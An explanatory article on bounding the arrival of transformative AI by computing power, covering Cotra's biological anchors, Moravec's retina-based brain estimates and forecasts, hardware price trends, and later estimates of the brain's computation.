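# Brain computation and training compute as bounds on when transformative AI could arrive

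## What would it mean to bound AI's arrival by computing power?

To forecast AI's arrival from computing power, forecasters estimate how much arithmetic a sufficiently capable machine would need to do, and when computers will do that much at a price somebody will pay. They usually base the first estimate on the human brain, the one system known to have the abilities in question. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, made the best-known early forecast of this kind in the 1980s by comparing the brain with the computers of his day. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, shifted the focus from the computing power needed to run such a machine to the computation needed to train it. Its "biological anchors" are quantities taken from biology and used as guesses at how much computation training would require.

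An estimate of the computing power needed for transformative AI can serve as a best guess, which gives a best-guess arrival date. It can also serve as a bound, either an amount that would be enough or an amount below which transformative AI can't be built. A bound can be useful even when the numbers are very rough, as they are here. But it depends heavily on its premises, which differ between the two kinds of bound.

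### What the forecasts try to date

The event is usually transformative AI, the "TAI" of Cotra's title. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy meant the comparison literally. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, found that most readers pictured something much smaller, so he charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars. Cotra, in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, quantified the transition as growth ten times faster than today's, with the world economy doubling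 every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

This definition specifies an AI's effects and leaves open how it works. A system without feelings could qualify, as could a collection of specialised programs that together did the work of one general program. The term is therefore useful for deciding what to care about but hard to use in calculations, since nobody can count the operations in an economic effect. Cotra instead considers a single trained system that would have the required impact if it were copied and put to work everywhere. She pictures something like a virtual human that could do a remote worker's job about as well and as cheaply. She thinks such a system would be sufficient, though perhaps not quite necessary.

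### Amounts, rates and training

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. It is a unit of amount, like a litre. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, is a rate, like litres per second. The abbreviations are easy to confuse. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) uses "FLOPs" as the plural of the amount, while *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on computing capacity and national power, uses "petaFLOPS" for a rate of 10^15 operations per second. Multiplying a rate by a time gives an amount, so a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day (86,400 seconds) performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Writers count numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

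Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, describes parameters as the learned values that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Training shows the network examples and adjusts these values. Running the trained network on new cases is called inference.

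Running compute is the rate of computation a finished system needs while it works, in FLOP/s, while training compute is the total used to produce it, in FLOP. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a network that classifies images. It uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture, and its training took about 10^19, a billion times more. Training takes more because it requires running the system over and over. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, played about five million games against itself while it learned.

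The older forecasts were based on the compute needed to run a human-level AI. As Cotra summarised them to Filan, they predicted that such AI would arrive at about the time when a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap, say $1,000 or $10,000. She thought this left out a large expense, because someone with a computer able to run the brain's program would still have to find that program, which in machine learning means training.

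### Where the lines cross

Whichever quantity forecasters choose, they estimate the requirement, project the supply, and find the date when the two meet. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary of Cotra's work, Karnofsky describes this date in money terms, as the year when AI laboratories can afford the training run they need. The same calculation can be done in FLOP.

Suppose that training a transformative system takes 10^24 FLOP and that the largest affordable training run today reaches 10^21. Supply must grow a thousandfold. If it grows fourfold a year, it will be 16 times larger after two years, 256 times after four and 1,024 times after five, so the lines meet in about five years. For a requirement *R*, a present supply *S* and a yearly growth factor *g*, the wait in years is

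*t* = log(*R*/*S*) / log(*g*).

These inputs are only illustrative. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4.

Crude estimates of the computing requirement can still be useful because the wait grows only with the logarithm of the requirement. If supply quadruples every year and the true requirement is ten times higher than the forecaster supposed, the wait lengthens by log(10)/log(4), or about 1.7 years. If supply only doubles every two years, the same error adds 6.6 years.

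Real growth rates cover most of that range. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023.

| Growth of supply | Years to close a thousandfold gap | Years a tenfold error adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year (leading language-model training) | 4.3 | 1.4 |
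| Fourfold a year (the example) | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 1.49-fold a year (AI chip performance per dollar) | 17 | 5.8 |
| Doubling every two years | 20 | 6.6 |

Most of the difference between the fivefold rate and the 49% rate comes from growth in spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, a pace that would take the cost of a run from $1 billion to $1 trillion in five and a half years. Spending cannot grow faster than the economy indefinitely, so a forecaster who extends the fivefold rate for decades is making a strong claim about budgets. If spending levels off, growth in available compute slows towards the 49% rate, and any error in the estimated requirement shifts the arrival date by more years. If hardware also stops improving, available compute may never reach the requirement.

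Some of the errors could be very large. Cotra told Filan that her estimate of the training requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude. If available compute grows fourfold each year, it would reach the top of that range 37 years after reaching the bottom. If it doubles every two years, the gap would be nearly 150 years.

### What a brain proves

The human brain can help put an upper bound on the minimum computing power needed for human cognitive tasks, because it already performs all of them. If a computer could reproduce whatever in the brain matters for those tasks with some number of FLOP/s, then that number is enough, though a smaller number might also work.

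Carlsmith uses a bridge to illustrate the limits of this inference. Suppose someone wants to build a brick bridge and knows of only one existing bridge. If that bridge is also brick, they can count its bricks and conclude that, say, 100,000 are enough, but the count doesn't show whether a better design would need half as many. If it is steel, they must first work out how many bricks could do the job of that much steel. The situation with brains and computers is closer to this second case. Carlsmith notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is required.

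An estimate that includes too much detail about the brain still gives a valid upper bound, but a loose one. Simulating every molecule would surely be enough, for example, but it would take so much computing power that the bound would be of little use. Leaving out a process the brain relies on is a worse mistake, because the estimate is then no longer a valid upper bound.

The claim that a given amount of computing power is enough depends on two conditions. The first is that memory and the speed of moving data are adequate, which Carlsmith assumes but which is often not true in practice. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the strengths of its synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. The second condition is the right software, which for Carlsmith includes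 trained networks as well as hand-written programs. He adds that such software may be very hard to create, so a computer could be fast enough and still have nothing suitable to run.

People also treat the estimate of the brain's computation as a minimum that machines must reach before they can do what people do. This assumes that engineers will not find a method that needs less computation than the brain's. The existence of brains does not support that assumption, and for some tasks it is false. A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster than any person, using a tiny fraction of any serious estimate of the brain's computation.

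The premise has some support if a machine must match the whole range of human abilities. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected that the brain performs at least some tasks with close to maximal efficiency and uses most of its resources on them. If he is right, a machine that matches people on everything could not use much less computation than a brain does. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim. Cotra, speaking to Filan, compared human designs with evolved ones. Eyes are smaller than cameras, resolve more detail and take less energy to make, and they developed over a vastly longer period. Her other example is mixed, since solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves do but are far more expensive to manufacture. She also expects human designs to keep improving, so this kind of evidence is better suited to guessing what today's machines need than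 to setting a minimum for all future ones. A transformative system might also not need the full range of human abilities.

The same reasoning is harder to apply to training compute, because it is unclear which biological process counts as training. One candidate, the lifetime anchor, is the computation a single brain does while growing up, roughly 10^24 FLOP. However, a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, so this figure shows only that 10^24 FLOP is enough for a learner with an equally good start. The other candidate, the evolution anchor, is all the computation done by nervous systems during evolution. Cotra's report puts it at about 10^41 FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude more than the lifetime anchor.

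### From amounts to dates

An upper bound on the computing power AI requires suggests a latest arrival date, and a lower bound suggests an earliest one. Both dates also depend on how fast the supply of computing power is projected to grow. A cautious forecaster will assume slow growth when arguing that enough computation will be available by some year, and fast growth when arguing that AI cannot arrive before some year.

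Algorithmic progress complicates both projections, because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra states the requirement for 2020 methods and then lowers it over time. An equivalent approach keeps the requirement fixed and multiplies the physical supply by the gain in efficiency since a base year. The product is called effective compute. If hardware and spending together raise supply fourfold a year and methods double in efficiency each year, effective compute grows eightfold a year, and the thousandfold gap closes in 3.3 years instead of five. A forecaster must count the gain only once, as either a lower requirement or a larger supply. The bigger danger is to estimates of the earliest possible date, because a minimum requirement that holds for 2020 methods may not hold for those of 2030, and a single unforeseen shortcut can invalidate it.

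A latest date for transformative AI could prove too early if something else is missing once enough computing power is available. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, concedes that Cotra's framework "acts as if" computing power were the only major obstacle, and that it probably isn't. Developers also need training data, researchers, someone willing to pay, and a way to give a system a huge number of tries at the task that matters, which could be prohibitively hard for something like scientific research. These obstacles don't undermine an earliest date, because they can only make AI arrive later.

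The case for a latest date therefore rests on the belief that computing power is the main constraint and that the other requirements will be met once there is enough of it. Epoch AI, in a guide to Cotra's report, points out that many of the methods behind recent successes were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more computing power. This is decent evidence that hardware used to be the constraint, but weaker evidence that it will be the last one, because a list of successful methods leaves out any that had enough computing power and still failed. Epoch AI calls the date for training one giant model a "soft upper bound" on the date of transformative AI. This is an unusually brute-force route, so one that needs less computation might well get there first, but nothing guarantees that the brute-force route will work on schedule.

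Such a bound can leave much uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive, as Karnofsky's forecast shows. He thought that by 2060 developers would be able to afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing, and that they would have had decades to deal with the other obstacles. On that basis, he said he would be at least mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then, and he put the probability of its arrival by that date at 50%.

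## How did Moravec estimate the brain's computation?

Moravec built robots that steered by camera, and in the early 1970s the mainframe he used at Stanford was far too slow for the job. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought it needed faster computers, and he tried to work out how much faster, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

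Moravec's early estimates were crude. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he guessed how many simple image operations the human visual system performs each second and timed his own program on one of them. He concluded that the standard AI research computer was a hundred thousand to a million times too slow, and that engineers could close the gap in ten years. By the mid-1980s he had narrowed the comparison to the retina, a well-understood part of the visual system.

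Moravec measured computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a basic step of a program, such as adding two numbers or storing a result. One MIPS is therefore only roughly equal to a million FLOP/s, but that is close enough for estimates this rough.

### From the retina to the whole brain

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It contains about 100 million neurons and sends its output to the rest of the brain along the million fibres of the optic nerve. Each fibre signals an edge (a difference in light over space) or a movement (a difference over time) in one small patch of the image. The retina therefore makes about a million detections per picture, and it seems to process about ten pictures a second.

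Robot vision programs did similar work, so Moravec knew roughly what it cost a computer. A program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, multiplied these figures as follows:

- A million detections at 100 instructions each take 100 million instructions per picture.
- Ten pictures a second take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, for the retina.
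- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the third step. The first two compare a known task with programs that do it, but the third assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain does as much useful computation as a cubic millimetre of retina. The size ratio is also approximate. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which makes the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, at least 30,000 times larger. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he described the retina as two centimetres across, with only a tenth of a millimetre of its thickness processing images. This circuitry weighs 0.02 grams, and the brain weighs 75,000 times as much. He rounded the result to the same 100 million MIPS. A factor of two or three hardly matters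 here, but the estimate would be far off if the rest of the brain did much more or much less computation per cubic millimetre than the retina.

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second allows only 1,000 for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His estimate instead assumed very efficient programs that would reproduce the combined function of groups of about a thousand neurons. Such programs existed for the retina's known functions, so 1,000 MIPS was a reasonable upper bound for those, but nobody had such programs for the rest of the brain. His whole-brain figure is therefore a guess at what would be enough, and the true requirement could be higher or lower.

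The method has the advantage of not depending on how neurons work. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), published with Moravec's replies in the same journal as the paper, Paul Hughes suggested that microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, might take part in the brain's computation, in which case the estimate should rise at least a hundredfold. Włodzisław Duch saw no evidence that microtubules compute anything. Moravec replied that his method worked either way, because the retina detects edges and motion at a million points ten times a second, whatever happens inside its cells, and a 1,000-MIPS computer can do the same. He allowed one exception, which was that the retina might also produce "results no one yet suspects".

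### Volume or number of neurons

Ten years earlier, in his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec had estimated the brain's computation at 10^13 operations per second, a tenth of the later figure. The difference came from how he scaled up from the retina. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec 1991) restates the 1988 numbers as a billion computations per second for the retina and ten trillion for the brain, a factor of 10,000 instead of the later 100,000. In 2004 he explained that he had first scaled up by the number of neurons and then switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

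This explains why the estimate rose but doesn't quite reproduce the original number. The neuron counts in his 1998 paper, 10^8 for the retina and 10^11 for the brain, give a ratio of 1,000 and an estimate of 10^12. To get 10^13, he would have had to assume 10^12 neurons in the brain, the top of the range then in use. *Brain limits*, an essay on the computer scientist Ralph Merkle's website, scales up the retina in the same way with 10^10 to 10^12 neurons in the brain. It uses a higher figure for the retina, 10^10 operations per second, and gets 10^12 to 10^14 for the brain.

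Anders Sandberg, who worked on computer models of the brain, criticised Moravec's switch to volume in a 1998 comment because he thought the retina and brain differ too much in structure for their volumes to be comparable. He estimated that the brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's 100 million MIPS might be "one or two orders of magnitude too small". But multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by Sandberg's ratio gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS, which would make Moravec's figure 10 to 100 times too large.

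A separate calculation by Sandberg gave a higher estimate. He divided the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, into about 10^8 columns of around 100 neurons each. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links. At 100 pulses per second and one instruction per pulse, these links require 10^16 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's estimate.

| Method | Instructions or operations per second |
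|---|---|
| Retina scaled by neuron count, 10^11 neurons in the brain | 10^12 |
| Retina scaled by neuron count, 10^12 neurons in the brain | 10^13 |
| Retina scaled by volume (Moravec, 1998) | 10^14 |
| Pulses between cortical columns (Sandberg) | 10^16 |

Moravec did not mention the slip in his reply. He defended using volume by arguing that two small neurons need about as much material and energy as one neuron of twice the size, so evolution should favor as much computation as possible per unit of volume, whatever the number of cells. He added that a single neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. He thought counting pulses was a poor measure because the amount of switching inside a system can differ greatly from the amount of useful computation it produces.

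Sandberg pointed out that the retina is flat and highly optimised, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more. Moravec accepted that the retina was untypical and said he would have used another part of the brain if he had known of a convincing computer equivalent. Evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into other tissue because sight is so important and the retina has to be thin and transparent. That would make his estimate too high. But evolution is freer to find good designs for tissue that needn't be transparent, which would make the estimate too low. The exchange doesn't settle which effect is larger. Most later estimates, made by other methods, are higher than his.

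### Deep Blue and the 1-MIPS computers

Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess play was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, though its general-purpose processors ran at only about 1,000 MIPS. Three million MIPS is about one-thirtieth of Moravec's estimate, and he found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was only one-thirtieth efficient at chess, a strange task for a human brain.

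This is a weak check, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. The fraction would have been about a third under the 1988 estimate and about one three-hundredth under an estimate ten times higher than the 1998 one, and either could have seemed plausible. Deep Blue also played by searching through enormous numbers of moves, which people don't do, so its computing needs may have little to do with Kasparov's.

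His other argument was that the history of AI showed computing power setting the pace of progress. Many researchers saw little progress in AI between 1960 and 1990, although general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold. Moravec replied that they had been using slow machines, and that a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, attributed this to shrinking budgets. AI groups had $10 million computers in the mid-1960s, $1 million computers in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. As hardware became cheaper, they had spent less and bought more machines rather than faster ones. After 1990 there was little left to save, and speeds rose to about 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to recognise speech, read text and drive cars across the country. Chess programs had improved steadily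 throughout, and chess was the field in which sponsors lent researchers their biggest computers.

The economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer speed mattered for progress in AI. If it was the typical researcher's, a funder could speed up progress by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. In Moravec's simple version of this, a thousand researchers each start with a 100-MIPS computer that doubles in speed every year, so each has 100 million MIPS in year 20. If the funder keeps only ten researchers and spends the savings on hardware, those ten reach that speed in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, a concession that AI needed more than fast computers. Hanson replied that the model still didn't include how many trials were required or how much each would cost.

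Hanson also thought Moravec had picked favourable examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because those fields seemed to be limited by computer speed. They had chosen problems that seemed to be limited by how many facts a program contained, and they attributed their slow progress to the number of facts people had to encode. Faster computers would not obviously help with encoding them.

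Moravec responded that these researchers had tried to copy only the conscious surface of human thought. He said that most human intelligence was unconscious and needed trillions of operations per second "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson then asked whether acquiring those terabytes would also keep pace with hardware. Moravec allowed that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but he maintained that computing power was the limit at the time. Hanson had the stronger argument, since a fast computer does not by itself supply knowledge. Neither of them spelled out that a program can acquire knowledge by training on huge collections of text, which turns much of the knowledge problem into a need for more computation, along with the data.

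### The dates he gave

Moravec separately forecast when hardware as powerful as a brain would be available at a stated price and when machines would have human intelligence. Later writers have often treated these as one forecast.

| Year of forecast | Hardware | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 10^13 operations per second before 2010 in a supercomputer costing $10 million, and by 2030 in a personal computer costing $1,000 | Robots with human intelligence common within fifty years, so by 2038 |
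| 1998 | 10^14 instructions per second in supercomputers within about a decade, and in home computers before 2030 | Machines match people at everything within half a century, so by about 2048 |
| 2008 | 10^14 instructions per second in personal computers in 20 or 30 years, so between 2028 and 2038 | A freely moving robot with human intellect by 2040 |

Moravec's 1988 hardware dates depended on computers continuing to improve at the same rate. The AI date comes from the opening sentence of *Mind Children*, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews (1988). The Social Science Research Council published a description of the book in which machines reach human equivalence sooner, within forty years. *Hans Moravec*, an archive page for the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduces the claim that Moravec "predicted human-level AI by 2010", which fits neither date. In 1988 he gave 2010 as the date for the supercomputer.

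He did not always keep the two apart himself. In one of his 1998 replies he wrote of working patiently "towards AI around 2020", earlier than most of his own dates for cheap hardware. The last row of the table comes from Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), which updates his 1999 article and which writers often date to 2009. The 1999 version already gave 30 or 40 years, which ends at almost the same dates, and both versions gave 2040 for human-level robots. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, nevertheless took the 2008 version as a sign that he had pushed his forecast back because computers were no longer getting cheaper so quickly.

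### How the hardware forecasts fared

In 2004 Moravec reported that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their combined speed at over 10^13 operations per second. That met his 1988 forecast for supercomputers about six years early and for less money. In 2008 the Roadrunner machine at Los Alamos passed 10^15 FLOP/s. Moravec had said in 1998 that supercomputers would need a tenth of that speed within a decade.

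In *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, Grace (2015) used an empirical formula to convert Moravec's 100 million MIPS into about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Hardware then cost about $3 per billion FLOP/s, so a machine that fast cost around $90,000. Grace found that prices fell tenfold about every four years. At that rate, the same machine would have cost $1,000 in about 2023, well inside the window Moravec gave for cheap computers.

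Graphics cards, which do most of the arithmetic in a home computer used for AI, give broadly the same result. By Nvidia's figures, the $699 GTX 1080 Ti of 2017 performed about 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s, enough for the 1988 estimate. The RTX 3080 of 2020 reached about 3 × 10^13 at the same launch price, which matches Grace's conversion of the 1998 estimate. Without her conversion, the 1998 estimate is 10^14 FLOP/s, which was reached in 2025, when Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999. These are peak speeds, and the prices exclude the rest of the computer. Even so, the forecasts from 1988 and 1998 had roughly come true by 2026, four years before their deadline. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls the 1988 forecast "remarkably accurate".

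Moravec also estimated how much the brain stores. He assumed one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, which gave 100 million megabytes. He was pleased that this came to one megabyte per MIPS, the typical ratio in computers for decades. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, about 3,000 times less than he thought a brain-like machine would need. If his storage estimate is right, no $1,000 computer is close to matching the brain.

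Moravec's forecasts of AI itself are harder to judge. The year 2020 passed without human-level AI, but most of his dates are still in the future. One intermediate forecast, that robots with the minds of lizards would be able to do almost any simple chore by 2010, clearly failed. He also expected machines to develop perception and movement first, as animals did, and human-like reasoning last. Gwern points out that language models now write, program and reason well while robots lag behind.

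Grace also questioned the $1,000 threshold. A computer that lasts three years and replaces somebody earning $50 an hour is worth about $1 million, so people should have been willing to buy brain-equivalent hardware more than a decade before it cost $1,000. By 2015 they could rent it for about $3 an hour. If Moravec's estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, she wrote, the robot revolution should already have begun. It hadn't, so at least one of those premises was wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, rejects this whole method of predicting when AI will arrive in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*.

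### Training once and copying the result

Moravec foresaw part of the training computation that Cotra found missing from the older forecasts. In 1998 he wrote that animals have to learn individually, but one machine can learn and pass the result to others. Developers were already training text and speech programs over months or years, so that each customer's copy worked from the start. He expected factories to process large sets of training data on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as any that would fit in a robot, then copy the results into huge numbers of robots with modest processors.

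Moravec didn't say how long the training would take, so his remark is not an estimate of training compute. A factory computer 1,000 times as fast as his figure for the brain would execute 10^17 instructions per second, or about 3 × 10^24 in a year. That is about three times the lifetime anchor, but less than a hundredth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates went into Grok 4.

None of this affected his dates, which depended on the price of the computer inside the robot. He saw no reason to use a $20 million supercomputer "to develop one ersatz-human" when there were millions of real humans to hire. David Villa, another commentator, thought the money would be well spent, even if it only proved that human-level AI was possible. Moravec replied that the true cost would be hundreds of millions of dollars and that too few people saw the need. But his own point about copying weakens the comparison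 with a single worker. A $20 million computer that trained the program for a million robots would cost $20 per robot. The robots would still need cheap processors, but the training could begin long before a brain-sized computer cost $1,000.

Moravec also told Hanson that evolution had needed no more than about 10^18 "survival experiments", including failures, to produce intelligence, and that engineers had already covered much of the same ground. He took this as evidence that a feasible amount of trial and error would be enough for AI. The figure counts lives but not the computation in each one. If every experiment took as much computation as a human childhood, about 10^24 FLOP, repeating them all would take 10^42 FLOP, or about 2 × 10^15 training runs the size of Grok 4's. Most of the animals had far smaller brains than a human child and lived for less time than a childhood lasts, so the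 actual computation per experiment would be much lower, but Moravec never estimated it.

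## How much computation do later estimates give the brain?

Estimates since Moravec's range from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second. Some of this spread comes from disagreement about how neurons work, but most of it arises because forecasters are estimating two different things. Some estimate how much computation a machine would need to do the tasks a brain does, while others estimate how much it would need to simulate the brain's tissue, down to its cells, proteins or molecules.

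Carlsmith uses a chip that engineers understand completely to show how far apart the two answers can be. The V100, a 2017 chip for AI work, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Somebody who didn't know how the chip worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick to simulate it, or 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip itself performs only about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the simulation would need about 200,000 times as much computation as the chip performs.

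### The brain's tasks and the brain's tissue

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who popularised forecasts like Moravec's, estimated in 1999 that the brain has 10^14 connections, each making 200 calculations a second. That gives a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, which writers usually round to 10^16. In 2005 he also scaled up from programs that did the work of small brain regions, much as Moravec had, and got 10^14 to 10^15. He gave an upper bound of 10^19 for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce someone's personality, because he allowed 1,000 calculations each time a signal crossed a connection.

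The largest figures come from research on whole brain emulation. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, describes this as scanning a brain, decoding its circuits and running a program that matches the brain's functions one to one. Anyone copying a brain without fully understanding it must decide how much detail to include. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated the computation needed at several levels of detail.

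| What the program models | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and the pulses between them (a "spiking network") | 10^18 |
| The cells' chemistry as well | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants put the necessary level of detail somewhere between the spiking network and the cells' chemistry. The compute estimates for those two levels differ by seven orders of magnitude, and the participants were not a random sample of neuroscientists. The estimates are also rough. Carlsmith noticed that the inputs for the spiking network (10^15 elements, 10 FLOP per element and 1,000 updates a second) seem to give 10^19 FLOP per second instead of 10^18.

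Forecasts of transformative AI depend on how much computation it takes to perform the brain's tasks, whether or not its tissue is simulated. The computation needed to emulate a brain is therefore only a loose upper bound, and it is harder to find a smaller amount that would still be enough.

### Counting spikes

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. He gave most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's cells just well enough to reproduce its abilities. He reasoned that what happens inside a cell can affect behaviour only through the signals the cell sends to others, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out the rest of the cell's machinery.

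Neurons signal mainly by firing brief electrical pulses, or spikes. A spike travels along a fibre to the neuron's synapses, and at each synapse it pushes the receiving neuron towards firing or away from it. The calculation counts these arrivals:

- About 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each have 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in total.
- If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second.
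- At 1 to 100 FLOP per arrival, the brain needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The firing rate is much lower than in most earlier estimates. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for all of them to fire that fast. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes a second, and that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Electrodes may detect the most active cells and miss less active ones, which would have inflated older measurements. With Kurzweil's 10^14 connections and one FLOP per spike, Carlsmith's firing rates give only 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

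One FLOP per arrival is enough if a spike only adds a fixed amount, the strength of the synapse, to the receiving neuron's voltage. But the effect of a real synapse rises and fades over milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for that and at least 10 more for learning. The upper figure of 100 covers both and leaves some room for anything else the simple model omits.

A program must also compute whether the receiving neuron fires. It may have to repeat this at every small time step, so the total computation may not be minor, even though synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one. The amount depends on the neuron model.

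| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold of the kind used in AI, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron, updated every millisecond | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations for the currents through the cell's membrane, updated every 0.1 milliseconds | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |

These compute estimates happen to cover the same range as the estimate from counting spikes. Carlsmith thought the Hodgkin–Huxley equations were more than the brain's tasks required, and he expected many computational neuroscientists to agree.

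Learning is one of the biggest uncertainties, since nobody knows what rule the brain uses to change its synapses. In artificial networks, the most common learning method roughly doubles or triples the computation needed to run the network, and simple biological rules take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per change. Carlsmith therefore used the same range of 1 to 100 FLOP per spike to cover learning as well. He expected the brain's other signals to add little computation. Hormone-like chemicals spread slowly and reach whole groups of cells at once. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron.

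His most consequential choice was to count computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which explains much of the gap between his range and Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a spiking network. A program that updated every synapse once a millisecond, active or not, would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. A synapse that receives one spike a second is idle for 999 of those 1,000 updates. Skipping them is sensible if nothing important happens at an idle synapse, although common AI hardware doesn't skip unnecessary operations efficiently.

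The true requirement could also lie below 10^13. Neurons are noisy, and the brain may use many of them to represent one quantity reliably. Researchers have found that about ten variables describe most of the activity in local networks of thousands of neurons. A computer's components aren't noisy, so it might need only those variables. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his findings, Carlsmith (2020) considers the arguments for figures below his range stronger than those for figures above it.

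### Comparisons with machines

Carlsmith's functional method applies Moravec's approach to the visual cortex as well as the retina. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do, uses 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the network would need 10^10 FLOP/s to match that rate.

Scaling this up requires two guesses. In his middle case, Carlsmith supposed that a truly human-level classifier would need 100 times more computation, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that it would match what 1% of the visual cortex does. That share of the visual cortex contains between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain comes to 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other guesses gave him results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

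He admitted that he more or less made up these inputs. The visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, so the share of it that classifies images may not be a meaningful quantity. He compared the problem to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" The calculation is weak evidence that the spike-based range isn't far too low. To get well above 10^17, one would have to assume that the network does a tiny part of the visual cortex's work, or that human-level vision needs far more computation than the network does.

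The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Christiano estimated that the brain's neurons together send about 10^11 bytes a second to their neighbours and 10^9 across longer distances. A V100 GPU moves 10^12 bytes a second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to other chips. If evolution made the brain about as good at computation as at communication, relative to a V100, the brain should compute no faster than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

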